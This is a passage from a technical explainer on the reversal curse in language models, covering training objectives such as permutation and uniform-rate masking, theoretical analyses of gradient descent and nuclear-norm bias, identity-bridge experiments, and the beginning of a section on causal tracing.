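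Written reasoning before the answer helped much more. It raised GPT-5's score on stored facts by 12 points for forward queries and 19 for reverse ones, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2. The gap did not narrow for the Gemma 3 models, which had no special training for reasoning and were only told to think step by step. Reasoning could help by turning a reverse query into forward ones. For example, a model asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son could think of likely actors and recall each one's mother. The results do not show whether models do this.

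In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) also found that reasoning lets models answer simple factual questions that they otherwise almost never get right, even when the questions need no intermediate steps. But when a model invents facts while reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be wrong.

The best available figures on this gap describe models from early 2026 and before, working from memory. For the strongest of these models, the gap on Wikipedia facts is modest without reasoning and can be very small with it. Nobody appears to have published measurements for models released in the second half of 2026 or for models with web search, or a repeat of the celebrity test on current systems. Web search should help when it finds a page that states the fact, because the model can then read the answer from its prompt.

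## Why does left-to-right prediction leave the reverse question untrained?

A sentence that puts Paris before France trains an autoregressive model to predict France from Paris, but not Paris from France. In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) developed this observation into a general account of the reversal curse and derived testable predictions from it.

### Many orders, one probability

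The left-to-right product is only one factorization of a text's probability. For a text of D tokens, let σ be any ordering of the positions 1 to D. The chain rule of probability then gives

P(x₁, …, x_D) = P(x_σ(1)) · P(x_σ(2) | x_σ(1)) · … · P(x_σ(D) | x_σ(1), …, x_σ(D−1))

A text of D tokens has D! = D × (D − 1) × … × 1 such orderings, or 6 for three tokens and over 3.6 million for ten. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that they all give the text the same probability. Each factor is the probability of the tokens so far divided by the probability of those tokens without the newest one. When the factors are multiplied, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving only the probability of the whole text.

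The proof applies to a true probability distribution, which a network only approximates. Luo and colleagues point out that a model trained on one factorization does not explicitly learn the predictions used in another.

Two tokens are enough to see the problem. Let x₁ be "Paris" and x₂ be "France", and write p for the model's own probabilities. Left-to-right training minimises the loss

L = −log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁)

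The first term makes the model more likely to begin with "Paris", and the second makes it more likely to continue with "France". The other factorization, p(x₂) · p(x₁ | x₂), includes the probability of "Paris" given "France", which is not in the loss. Two models could therefore have the same loss even if one always answers the reverse query correctly and the other never does.

Kitouni and colleagues generalise this into a definition. A model trained in the order σ₀ suffers from the *factorization curse* if, for some other order σ,

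∏ p(x_σ(t) | x_σ(<t)) ≠ ∏ p(x_σ₀(t) | x_σ₀(<t))

where the products run over t from 1 to D and σ(<t) stands for the positions that come before step t in that order. Read literally, this covers almost every trained network, because two long products of approximate numbers will rarely match exactly. The useful part is what they add to it, that a model can be optimal in its training order and still perform poorly in another. Even then, the definition mostly restates the reversal curse in more general terms, so its value depends on whether it predicts anything new.

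### Two predictions

The factorization account implies that training on every text twice, once normally and once with its tokens reversed, should not fix the reversal curse for names of more than one token. If each word is a token, "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" reversed begins with "Pfeiffer Lee Mary" and ends with "Cruise Tom", which trains the model to write "Cruise" after the mother's name and "Tom" after "Cruise". But the answer to the reverse query has to begin with "Tom", and neither version of the sentence trains the model to predict "Tom" from the mother's name alone. To train that prediction, the reversed text would have to keep each name in its normal order.

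A model that also writes its answers backwards does not have this problem. *LEDOM* (2025) describes a language model trained entirely from right to left, which could supply the missing beginning of "… is the author of Harry Potter". This is one example about a very well-known fact, so it illustrates the point more than proves it.

The other prediction is that masked models such as BERT will fail on the reverse question, even though they use the text on both sides of a gap. BERT usually learns with a fixed 15 per cent of the tokens hidden, so training hides all three tokens of a three-token name only 0.15³, or about 0.3 per cent, of the time. In most other cases the model can guess the hidden part of the name from the visible part, and learns little about the link to the other entity. Kitouni and colleagues add that a model trained at one masking rate may do badly when it has to write an answer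 of arbitrary length.

### Training on every order

If the trouble is that training covers only one order, the direct solution is to cover them all. *Permutation language modelling* does this by drawing a random order for each text and predicting the tokens in that order:

L_PLM = −E_σ Σₜ log p(x_σ(t) | x_σ(<t))

Here E_σ is the average over all D! orders. Because the average of several logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average, −L_PLM is a lower bound on the log-probability of the text, and training raises that bound. *XLNet* (2019) used this objective but, for practical reasons, predicted only the last few tokens of each order. Kitouni and colleagues argue that this limits what XLNet can store, because those tokens may not include a whole name.

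*Uniform-rate masking*, which they call MLM-U, reaches the same goal by hiding tokens:

L_MLM-U = −E_σ Eₜ [ D / (D − t + 1) · Σ log p(x_τ | x_σ(<t)) ]

Training draws a random order and a random cutting point t between 1 and D, the length of the text. The tokens before the cut stay visible, and the model predicts each of the remaining D − t + 1 tokens, written x_τ, from the visible ones. In a random order, every hidden token is equally likely to come next, so averaging the loss over all of them gives the same expected loss as predicting only the next one. The fraction in front of the sum turns it into that average and scales it to the full length of the text.

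Since every cutting point is equally likely, the share of hidden tokens is spread evenly between almost none and all of them. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) writes this kind of objective more simply, with a masking rate r drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and the loss multiplied by 1/r. Masked diffusion models are trained with this objective, and *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (2025) uses "masked diffusion models" and "any-order autoregressive models" interchangeably.

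For two tokens, both objectives reduce to

L = −½ [ log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₂) + log p(x₁ | x₂) ]

The last term is the one that left-to-right training lacks.

### Tests on pairs and biographies

Kitouni and colleagues compared these objectives on pairs of short codes. They call the two codes in each pair "key" and "value", unrelated to the keys and values of a feed-forward layer. Every code had its own tokens, so the models could not use shared or familiar parts. The models were trained on all the pairs and some of the forward and reverse queries, then tested on the remaining queries.

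They also used invented biographies of 10,000 people, in the style of Allen-Zhu and Li. In the forward query, the model had to produce the date of birth from a full name, and in the reverse query, the name from the date. The table shows exact-match accuracy in per cent.

| Training objective | Pairs, forward | Pairs, reverse | Biographies, forward | Biographies, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
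| Left to right, with token-reversed copies | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Masking at a fixed 15% | 21 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Permutation modelling | 100 | 100 | 100 | 72 |
| Uniform-rate masking | 100 | 100 | 100 | 68 |

Both predictions held. Token reversal made no difference, and fixed-rate masking removed the gap between the two directions only because it did badly in both. The objectives used different network designs, which could have affected the comparison, but the researchers report consistent results with the same design for all.

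Other fixed rates did little better. With masking at 40 or 85 per cent, reverse accuracy was at most 28 per cent on the pairs and 8 per cent on the biographies. The failure at 40 per cent is better evidence for the other reason, the mismatch between a single masking rate and the varied conditions in which a model has to write answers, because it can't be explained by training rarely hiding whole names. If both names have three tokens, a fixed rate of 40 per cent hides the whole source and leaves the whole target visible about 1.4 per cent of the time, compared with only 0.7 per cent for a rate drawn uniformly at random.

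Reverse accuracy on the biographies rose slowly under uniform-rate masking. It was still rising after 20,000 training steps, long after forward accuracy had reached 100 per cent. Kitouni and colleagues suggest that the right combination of visible and hidden tokens may come up too rarely.

### An independent check on reversed text

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, had already tested word-by-word reversal on a similar task. Their training data contained every pair in the forward order and half of the pairs in the reverse order too. When they added word-reversed copies of this data, accuracy on the remaining reverse queries was 95.8 per cent for names of two words, 16.9 per cent for three and 2 per cent for five. Without those copies, accuracy was zero at every length.

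The prediction is therefore right about long names but too strong for short ones. The training data did not contain the two-word answers in the order the test required, but the models still produced nearly all of them. They had apparently learned to turn a reversed name around, so a missing training signal does not always lead to failure.

Golovneva and colleagues gave a model all six facts from a person's biography and asked for the name. After training with word-by-word reversal, the model gave the full name 0 per cent of the time but the last name alone 99.3 per cent of the time. This fits the order of prediction, because in the reversed text the last name is the first part of the name the model has to predict after the facts.

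When Golovneva and colleagues supplied only the date of birth, the model's accuracy at naming the person was zero, even after training on reversed text that kept names intact. The reversed biographies put the name after all the other facts, so the model learned to predict it from all of them together. Uniform-rate masking also trains the model to predict the name from smaller sets of facts, which probably explains how it reached 68 per cent with the date alone. The two experiments are not fully comparable, because Golovneva and colleagues used 100,000 people.

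### Relations that do not hold in both directions

A model could score 100 per cent on the pairs by treating every relation as symmetric. To check for this, Kitouni and colleagues built chains of three entities, A → B → C. The model should answer C when asked what B points to, and A when asked what points to B. A model that treated every relation as symmetric could not distinguish the two questions.

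When the model was trained on reversed copies that kept each entity intact, it gave the entity on the wrong side in 44 per cent of cases. Its accuracy was 54 per cent forward and 53 per cent in reverse. The likely cause is that reversing "A → B" gives "B → A", which looks like an ordinary statement that B points to A. After the researchers added tokens to mark the reversed text, the model scored 100 per cent in both directions and no longer made this error. Uniform-rate masking achieved the same results without any marking.

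Another test used a puzzle in which several paths lead out from one point and the model has to write the path to a given destination. Only the first step is hard, since every later step follows from the one before it. Left-to-right training scored 50 per cent, no better than picking a path at random, and token reversal scored 49 per cent. Uniform-rate masking solved the puzzle completely, which suggests that the choice of what to predict also matters for tasks other than recalling stored facts.

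### WikiReversal

Codes and template biographies are far simpler than real text, so Kitouni and colleagues also built WikiReversal, a test drawn from Wikipedia. They started from GenWiki, a collection of 1.3 million passages with labelled entities and relations. They kept facts whose subject came before the object in the passage, dropped relations with fewer than 500 examples, and removed any question with more than one answer in the data. This left 42,479 facts in 31 relations, such as birthplace, owner and spouse.

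Each fact has a forward and a reverse question. For a passage describing the Italian financier Agostino Magliani as a native of Laurino, the forward question is "Where was Agostino Magliani born?" and the reverse question is "Who was born in Laurino?" The models were trained on all the passages and on 80 per cent of the questions.

The researchers divided the questions in two ways. In the strict split, both questions about a fact went into the same set, either training or test, so a model had to rely on the passage. In the loose split, a model might have been trained on one of the two questions and tested on the other. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained Mistral 7B and trained the other models, which had about 100 million weights, from scratch. The scores are percentages.

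| Model | Strict, forward | Strict, reverse | Loose, forward | Loose, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, left to right | 21 | 5.2 | 20 | 9.0 |
| Small model, left to right | 14 | 4.3 | 28 | 6.2 |
| Small model, fixed-rate masking | 3.4 | 2.7 | 29 | 10 |
| Small model, uniform-rate masking | 11 | 7.9 | 66 | 46 |

Uniform-rate masking had the highest reverse score in both splits, but 7.9 per cent is still low, and the researchers do not count it as a success. It did far better in the loose split, where it could reverse a short question and answer instead of a long passage. The small left-to-right model's forward score does not fit this account, because it doubled in the loose split even though the extra practice questions put the answer before the name.

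Kitouni and colleagues conclude that uniform-rate masking can outperform a fine-tuned model 70 times as large, but the comparison is unfair to that larger model, Mistral. Each reverse question has only one answer in the data set, though some have several in reality. One asks who was born in Laurino, for example, and another asks who holds the title of Grand Ayatollah. A model trained on much of the web could give a correct answer that is marked wrong. Mistral's reverse score was already about 5 per cent when fine-tuning began, so the new passages seem to have taught it almost nothing in that direction.

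Learning every order also makes training harder. Luo and colleagues trained 27 GPT-2 models on neuroscience papers, with the text in forward, backward or scrambled order. The forward models predicted the text slightly better than the backward ones, and the scrambled ones did much worse. In *Simplifying the Modeling of Arbitrary Conditionals in Natural Language*, Lu, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue that a model trained on all orders wastes capacity, because many orders amount to the same question.

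Their alternative puts copies of the known tokens at the front, labelled with their original positions, and has the model predict the rest from left to right. The model can then be trained to predict early tokens from later ones while keeping the usual causal mask. The obstacle is therefore which tokens the model is trained to predict from which others, and this can be changed in a left-to-right transformer.

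### What the objective leaves unexplained

A direct test supports the central claim that a model needs practice at predicting the source. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained models with masking on three data sets and obtained reverse accuracies between 16.7 and 100 per cent. When they repeated the training without ever masking the source, so that the models never had to predict it, reverse accuracy fell to zero on all three. But practice at predicting the source was not always enough, since on the simplest data set BERT-style models succeeded reliably only if training sometimes masked the target too.

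Jeon and colleagues identify a gap in the argument that may be relevant here. Masking A in "A is B" trains the model to fill a blank *before* B, whereas answering the reverse query requires predicting a word *after* B. Practice at the first task need not improve the second. Kitouni and colleagues assume that such differences in wording and position mostly don't matter. Their results suggest that practice at one task does improve the other, but the objective alone cannot explain why.

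The account also has trouble explaining why left-to-right models fail so completely. By Bayes' rule,

P(x₁ | x₂) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) / Σₐ P(a) · P(x₂ | a)

where a runs over everything that could have stood in place of x₁. Left-to-right training covers every quantity on the right-hand side, so a perfect left-to-right model already determines the answer to the reverse query. Computing it is another matter. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible three-token names to add up. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, describe generating text in reverse as one of several tasks that are intractable for this reason, and train models to approximate the answer instead.

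However, a network would not have to compute the whole sum, because it could learn a shortcut from examples of other facts stated in both orders. Golovneva and colleagues included such examples for half of the pairs, and models trained the ordinary way still scored zero on the other half. The factorization account identifies which prediction went untrained, but it doesn't explain why the network failed to work it out. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) conjectures that the network represents the same entity inconsistently in different roles. Other explanations look at how training changes the weights.

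*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* reports reverse accuracy well above zero in a one-billion-parameter model after a change to only the training data, not the next-token objective. This result also weakens the claim by Kitouni and colleagues that the failure is inherent in next-token prediction.

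## What does gradient descent do to the weights?

*Gradient descent* trains a network in small steps, each of which moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on the current text. Berglund and colleagues sketch an explanation of the reversal curse based on these updates. An update on "A is B" may change the model's representation of A to include information about B. It would make sense to also change the representation of B to include information about A, but the update is "myopic" because it depends only on how well the model predicts B from A, not on whether the model will later have to predict A from B.

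This argument is incomplete because it would also imply that models fail on paraphrased questions. Training on a sentence doesn't directly train a model to predict its paraphrases, yet models answer paraphrased questions well as long as the names stay in the trained order. An update made for one prediction can improve another if both use the same weights. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their point does not rule out a model that has learned to store A and B symmetrically. An explanation therefore also has to show why an update that improves the forward prediction has so little effect on the reverse one.

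### One step on a table of logits

The simplest language model is a table with a row for each current token and a column for each possible next token. Every entry is a logit, and applying softmax to a row gives the probabilities of the next token. Each token is a *one-hot* vector, with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else, so multiplying the vector by the table picks out that token's row.

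Take four tokens, A, B, C and D, and set every logit to zero. Each token then has a probability of 0.25 after any other. Now train on the text "A B" with a step size of 1. The gradient of the loss −log p(B | A) with respect to row A is the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot vector of B. Gradient descent subtracts this gradient:

change in row A = (0, 1, 0, 0) − (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) = (−0.25, 0.75, −0.25, −0.25)

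| Current token | Next: A | Next: B | Next: C | Next: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two probabilities are now

p(B | A) = e^0.75 / (e^0.75 + 3e^−0.25) ≈ 0.475

p(A | B) = e^0 / 4e^0 = 0.25

A second step raises p(B | A) to about 0.65, and further steps bring it as close to 1 as desired. But p(A | B) stays at exactly 0.25, because none of these steps changes row B.

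Row B changes only when B is the current token in some training text. If the model also trains on "B C", the logit for C rises, the other logits in the row fall, and p(A | B) drops to about 0.175. The reverse answer, A, can therefore become less likely than a random guess, as it did in the toy model of Jeon and colleagues.

The table has room for a high logit in both places, and such a table would answer both queries. Gradient descent never moves towards it when the training text contains only "A B", so a lack of capacity does not explain the failure.

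### Why training on other pairs does not help

Real models do not have a separate row for every token. They represent tokens as vectors of a fixed length d and pass all of them through the same weights, so an update for A could affect B. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, proved that this effect is negligible under certain conditions. (They are a different team from the Zhu and colleagues who studied invented families.) Their *bilinear model* computes the logit of the next token y after the token x as

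ℓ(y | x) = xᵀΘy

Here x and y are the embedding vectors of the two tokens, and the d × d matrix Θ is the only part of the model that training changes. If the vectors are one-hot, Θ is the table of logits. Zhu and colleagues instead use random vectors, each with a length close to 1. When d is large, any two of these vectors are nearly orthogonal, so their dot product is close to 0.

A training step on the pair (x, y) adds a multiple of x(y − v̄)ᵀ to Θ, where v̄ is the average of all token vectors, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives them. The effect on the two logits is proportional to

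forward: (x · x)(y · y − v̄ · y)

reverse: (y · x)(y · x − v̄ · x)

The first factor is about 1 for the forward logit and about 0 for the reverse logit, so the gradient step changes the forward logit and hardly affects the reverse one.

A step on any other pair (u, w) also barely changes the reverse logit, because the change is proportional to y · u, which is close to 0. The theorems therefore cover a training set of n pairs, such as authors and their books, in which all but one appear in both orders and the last appears only as (x₁, y₁). The bilinear model still fails to reverse the last pair, even though the other examples could teach a model that these pairs are reversible.

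Theorem 1 makes this precise. Let L be the training loss and L_rev the reverse loss, −log p(x₁ | y₁). For any ε between 0 and 1, if d is large enough, then with high probability

L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε at every time t

For example, if ε is 0.01, the reverse loss is still at least 93 per cent of its initial value when the training loss has fallen to a thousandth of its own. The training loss would have to fall by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ before the bound allowed the reverse loss to halve. By Theorem 2, the training loss can fall below any target while the reverse answer remains at most about twice as likely as under random guessing.

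The theorems also cover a pretrained Θ, if it starts with nearly uniform probabilities for the new pairs. Zhu and colleagues conclude that even a model that already understood reversal would fail to apply it to new facts. In a bilinear model, "understanding reversal" could mean having a symmetric Θ, for which xᵀΘy always equals yᵀΘx. The first update on a one-directional pair would break that symmetry, because x(y − v̄)ᵀ is not symmetric. But this is a very limited form of understanding, and a large network might represent the rule differently.

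The proof also requires a dimension far larger than that of any real model. It needs d to be at least 10⁶n⁴m² times several logarithmic factors, where m is the size of the vocabulary. For 200 pairs and 800 tokens, that is more than 10²⁵ dimensions. Zhu and colleagues therefore tested smaller dimensions experimentally. The reversal curse persisted even when the dimension was much smaller than the vocabulary, and most of the learned token vectors were still nearly orthogonal. They report that in practice d only has to grow with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. These results support the mechanism, although the proof does not cover these cases.

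They also consider and reject two ways to force symmetry. One is to constrain the weights so that every forward update also improves the reverse prediction, but someone would have to build in this constraint by hand for each of a vast number of relations. The other is to use a symmetric loss, but this could teach the model to write "tall is John" after reading "John is tall".

### From the table to a transformer

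The bilinear model sees only one token at a time, so it cannot represent a relation. Zhu and colleagues extended the analysis to a one-layer transformer that reads three-token sentences of the form "A → B" or "B ← A", where the two arrows are inverse relations. They merged the embeddings and the value weights into one matrix Y, with a row and a column for every token. During training, the probability of each trained answer approaches 1, while the probability of an answer in the untrained direction never exceeds 1/M, where M is the vocabulary size. Jeon and colleagues prove an analogous result for their own one-layer autoregressive model.

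This transformer works much like the table of logits. Zhu and colleagues do not let the last token of the prompt, the arrow, attend to itself, so all the attention goes to the entity before it, and the prediction depends only on that entity's row of Y. The prediction is therefore the same for "→" and "←", and the model could not use the fact that they are inverses even if it had learned it. A version with a two-token relation, where attention has to pick out the entity, gives the same result, but only under stronger assumptions, including that the attention weights change much more slowly than Y during training.

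Their experiments with full-sized networks do not have this limitation. They trained 24-layer GPT-2-style transformers from scratch on 200 pairs of single-token entities. The training data contained both orders for 140 pairs and only one order, chosen at random, for the other 60. After 3,000 passes through the data, the models predicted the trained sentences almost perfectly. On the missing orders, they did no better than random guessing, averaged over ten runs.

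Zhu and colleagues also gave the models one entity on its own and recorded the logit of its partner. The logit was high in every direction that had appeared in training and close to zero in the missing ones, as in the table. The failure persisted with vocabularies of 20 to 2,000 tokens, 12 to 48 layers, three ways of encoding position, names of two or three tokens, and frozen embeddings. Freezing the embeddings is a useful control because Zhu and colleagues' one-layer analysis uses the same vector for a token whether the model reads it or predicts it, so learning to predict B could also change how the model reads B. They concede that this may link the two directions to some extent, but found the link weak.

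All the entities in these experiments were arbitrary tokens with nothing in common. In a related test, Zhu and colleagues trained models on "A → B" and "B → C" separately, and the models could go directly from A to C only when the three entities in each chain shared a token. Real names can be related too, since a parent and child often have the same surname. The theory therefore applies best to facts in which neither entity's name is a clue to the other.

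### How the storage of a matrix affects what it learns

In their theory, Zhu and colleagues merged weights that a transformer keeps separate. An attention layer stores a value matrix and an output matrix and applies one after the other, so the model uses their product. With enough dimensions, the product can represent everything that a single matrix can. But Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, found that gradient descent reaches different solutions depending on whether the two matrices are separate or merged.

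The choice arises because many different matrices fit the training data perfectly. Once a model answers every training question correctly, it can keep lowering its loss by making its weights larger. The weights then grow without limit, and only their proportions settle down. The tendency of training to settle on some solutions rather than others is its *implicit bias*. Huang and colleagues describe it in terms of the *margin*, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. Their theorem says that the proportions approach those of the smallest matrix W that has a margin of at least 1 on every training example. Two different measures of size apply:

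- If the model stores W as one matrix, the size is the *Frobenius norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
- If the model stores W as a product W_O W_Vᵀ, the size is the *nuclear norm*, the sum of the *singular values*, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its independent directions.

The nuclear norm appears because it measures how cheaply two factors can produce W:

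‖W‖∗ = min ½(‖W_O‖² + ‖W_V‖²), over all factors with W_O W_Vᵀ = W

where the norms on the right are Frobenius norms.

The norm affects the entries that no training example requires. A non-zero entry always increases the Frobenius norm, so unneeded entries stay at zero in a merged matrix. The nuclear norm tends to be lower for matrices built from a few repeated patterns, so filling in an unneeded entry can reduce it by completing a pattern.

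Huang and colleagues tested this on a one-layer model with 80 symbols representing people, four for each of 20 cities. The model learned every person's city but the language of only one person per city. A version that stored the factors separately inferred the other people's languages correctly. A version with a merged matrix fitted the training data equally well but inferred none of those languages, because the relevant entries stayed at zero.

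Completing a pattern is different from logical deduction. Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned five language models of 7 to 9 billion weights on arbitrary associations, such as one between the country where people live and the programming language they use. The models applied these associations to new people too, although less reliably than true ones. Huang and colleagues warn that merging the matrices, a common step in theoretical work, can change the result, so the theorem about the one-layer transformer may reflect the merging rather than how real models work.

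### When the reverse entry lowers the norm

The failure does not depend on merging the factors. Ma, Huang and colleagues proved in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* that a one-layer transformer with separate factors also fails when it trains only on forward facts. Their model has N pairs of entities and three relations: forward, reverse and identity. An identity example maps an entity to itself, as in "The name of Alice is Alice". The reverse relation's vector is the negative of the forward relation's vector, and the identity relation's vector is zero. Attention is fixed, with half on the entity and half on the relation.

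Theorem 3.3 shows that when a model trains on forward facts alone, the margin between the correct source and any other source is zero on a reverse query, so the model can only guess among the sources. Theorem 3.4 shows that when identity examples are added to the training data, the margin over every wrong answer is positive, so the model answers reverse queries correctly without having trained on any. Both theorems assume at least two pairs and a unique smallest matrix.

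Two small matrices show how identity examples can have this effect. Take a single pair (a, b), with a column for each input and a row for each output, the other way round from the table of logits. The forward fact puts a 1 at the lower left, where the input is a and the output is b. The entry at the upper right, x, is the reverse fact, which the training data leaves free. Identity examples put a 1 in each of the other two places:

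forward facts only: [[0, x], [1, 0]]

with identity examples: [[1, x], [1, 1]]

The nuclear norm of a 2 × 2 matrix is √(S + 2|D|), where S is the sum of the squared entries and D is the determinant. For the matrix without identity examples, this gives

√(1 + x² + 2|x|) = 1 + |x|

which is smallest at x = 0, so the reverse entry stays empty. For the matrix with them, it gives

√(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|)

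which is about 2.24 at x = 0, falls to 2 at x = 1 and then rises again. At x = 1 the two columns are identical, and one pattern does the work of two. A model that minimises the Frobenius norm would gain nothing from this, because √(3 + x²) is smallest at x = 0.

The example simplifies the real problem, which has more pairs and also has weights for the relations. Training also requires margins between right and wrong answers instead of fixing individual entries at 1. But Ma and colleagues confirmed the result by training a one-layer model on ten pairs. With forward facts alone, the model never got better at ranking the right reverse answer near the top. With identity examples, it answered every reverse query correctly, and its weights matched the predicted pattern.

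### How much the assumptions contribute

In the 2 × 2 example with x = 1, the model gives a and b the same logit whichever of them it receives. Its choice between them therefore depends on the relation, which makes the assumption about relation vectors very important. Forward training teaches the model to favour a target when it receives the forward relation. If the reverse relation's vector is the exact negative of the forward one, the same weights favour a source when the model receives the reverse relation, even though it never saw that relation in training.

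If the reverse relation instead had an unrelated vector that training never involved, it would contribute nothing to the logits. "Bob, reverse" would then give the same result as "Bob, identity", which the model has learned to answer with "Bob". So the identity examples help the model match each target to its source, but unless the model already treated the two relations as opposites, it would still repeat the name in the question.

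Ma and colleagues assume that a relation and its inverse point in exactly opposite directions. They justify this with classic results on word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". These results suggest that some relations correspond to a direction in vector space, but they do not show that inverse relations are exact opposites. "Husband" and "wife" appear in similar contexts, which would tend to make their vectors similar.

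Holding the attention weights fixed is more reasonable when a prompt contains only one entity and one relation, since both are relevant. Ordinary sentences contain many other words, and a real model has to learn which of them to attend to. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether the same bias toward simple matrices would remain if the attention weights were also changing.

### The test on a language model

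Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They randomly matched real first names to make 100 couples and, in a separate task, 100 parent–child pairs. After training on forward facts alone, the model's reverse accuracy was zero. Despite the theorem, it did not improve when they added the plain identity sentences "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob".

What worked was a different set of questions and answers:

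- "The name of Alice's husband is?", answered with "Bob" and repeated six times
- "The wife of Alice's husband is?", answered with "Alice"
- "The name of Bob is?", answered with "Bob"

After this training, the model answered "The wife of Bob is?" correctly for about half of the couples, and it did about as well on parents and children. Picking a source at random would be right 1 per cent of the time, so the model had learned many of the pairings.

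The theory motivates this wording. Ma and colleagues show that, in their one-layer model, reversal with identity examples is mathematically equivalent to the task with cities and languages. "Alice's husband" corresponds to a person whose city and language are both known, with his name, Bob, in place of the city and his wife, Alice, in place of the language. The training data gives only a name for the other "person", Bob, and the model infers that he has the same wife.

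In the one-layer model, the plain wording and the reworded version lead to the same optimisation problem, but in Llama one failed completely and the other worked half the time. One likely reason is that the model can copy "Alice" from "The wife of Alice's husband" without knowing anything about the marriage. Copying the name from "The wife of Bob is?" gives the wrong answer, "Bob". Within a few training steps, the model gave this answer almost every time. The share fell to about 10 per cent over the first 200 steps and then slowly rose again, reaching about 60 per cent with the plain identity sentences. This is the error to expect if the model does not treat "wife" as the opposite of "husband", although the experiment doesn't establish that as the cause.

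Repeating the forward fact made a large difference, which fits the idea that most of the learning should come from the informative sentences. Name length mattered even more. The model answered nearly 100 per cent of reverse questions correctly when the "names" were one-token numbers like "34", but only about 10 per cent when they were three-token names such as "Catalina". The theory treats each entity as a single token and does not explain this difference. Numbers also differ from names in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

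The results also depended on *weight decay*, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Ma and colleagues point to earlier work showing that weight decay pushes a product of two matrices towards a low nuclear norm. Reverse accuracy was 12 per cent at a weight decay of 0.15, 55 per cent at 0.30 and 33 per cent at 0.45. This peak is consistent with the theory, since too little decay would leave the preference for a low norm weak and too much would interfere with learning. But all three weight decay values are higher than usual, and the researchers searched for the best learning rate and weight decay. They also kept the sentences about each couple in the same batch. The accuracy of about 50 per cent therefore comes from a tuned procedure on isolated facts, and may not carry over to ordinary training.

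### Does the extra sentence contain the reverse fact?

Ma and colleagues argue that their identity sentences add no information about how the entities are related. This is logically true for a marriage between two people, because the wife of Alice's husband can only be Alice. But a sentence that adds no information can still change the weights. If the model internally resolves "Alice's husband" to Bob, then "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" trains it to produce the name "Alice" from a representation of Bob. That is very close to training on the reverse fact, even though the name "Bob" never comes before "Alice" in the text.

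The results support this interpretation. The plain sentence "The name of Alice is Alice", which doesn't mention the inverse relation, failed. The successful version included the word "wife" in a sentence about the right man. Both versions made the model practise producing the name Alice. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that such practice was necessary for reverse recall in models trained with masking, but it was not sufficient here.

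The researchers borrowed the idea from *Identity Bridge* (2025), which used identity examples to help models combine two facts, from A to B and from B to C. It reports that models began to answer such questions after previously failing them, though the benefit shrank as the tasks became more complex. It also suggests pretraining already gives language models a hidden form of the identity bridge, for example through practice at restating text. If that were enough, pretrained models should reverse facts much better than they do. Llama's failure with the plain identity sentences also suggests that the model needed something more specific.

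The recipe also depends on one-to-one relations. In the experiment every parent had exactly one child, but in real data Alice may have a sister, so training on a sentence that says the child of Alice's parent is Alice would sometimes teach the model something false. The same bias toward simple matrices that fills in a correct reverse entry can also fill in a wrong one, as it did with countries and programming languages.

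### How the two theories fit together

Both theories predict failure when the model trains only on "A is B", but they give different reasons. In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, the forward update has almost no effect on the weights that the reverse query needs. In Ma and colleagues' analysis, the weights are factors of a product, so an update can affect entries of the product that no training example covers. Training on forward facts alone still leaves the reverse entry at zero, because that gives the smallest nuclear norm.

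Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model may have to see A after B in the same sequence before it can predict A from B. Ma and colleagues' experiments are a counterexample, unless their reworded sentences count as the reverse fact. The two results are compatible because a factorised matrix tends to fill in unneeded entries, while a merged one does not.

The nuclear norm theory can also explain why training on 140 pairs in both orders did not help the 24-layer models with the other 60, even though these models store their weights as separate factors. In the simplified picture, each pair has its own rows and columns. A pair trained in both orders adds 2 to the nuclear norm, and a pair trained in one order adds 1 + |x|, regardless of the other pairs, so the norm is still smallest when x is zero. Identity examples are different because they change the pair's own rows and columns.

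This explanation is plausible, but it does not fully match real language models. The theorems about the nuclear norm describe where plain gradient descent ends up after unlimited training, whereas Ma and colleagues trained Llama for a limited time with AdamW, a different optimiser. The lemma behind these theorems guarantees only that the weights satisfy the conditions a minimum must meet, not that they reach the smallest matrix. Neither theory includes the feed-forward layers, which hold a large share of a transformer's weights and which Geva and colleagues interpreted as its key–value memory.

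## Where is the fact kept, and why can the object not retrieve it?

If feed-forward layers work as key–value memories, a model should store a fact as an entry that only one of the fact's two entities triggers. Researchers have tested this by altering a model's internal vectors while it completes a factual sentence.

### From "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris"

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced *causal tracing*, which finds the vectors that an answer depends on. For a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", it runs the model three times:

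1. In the clean run, the model answers correctly and the researchers save all its internal vectors.
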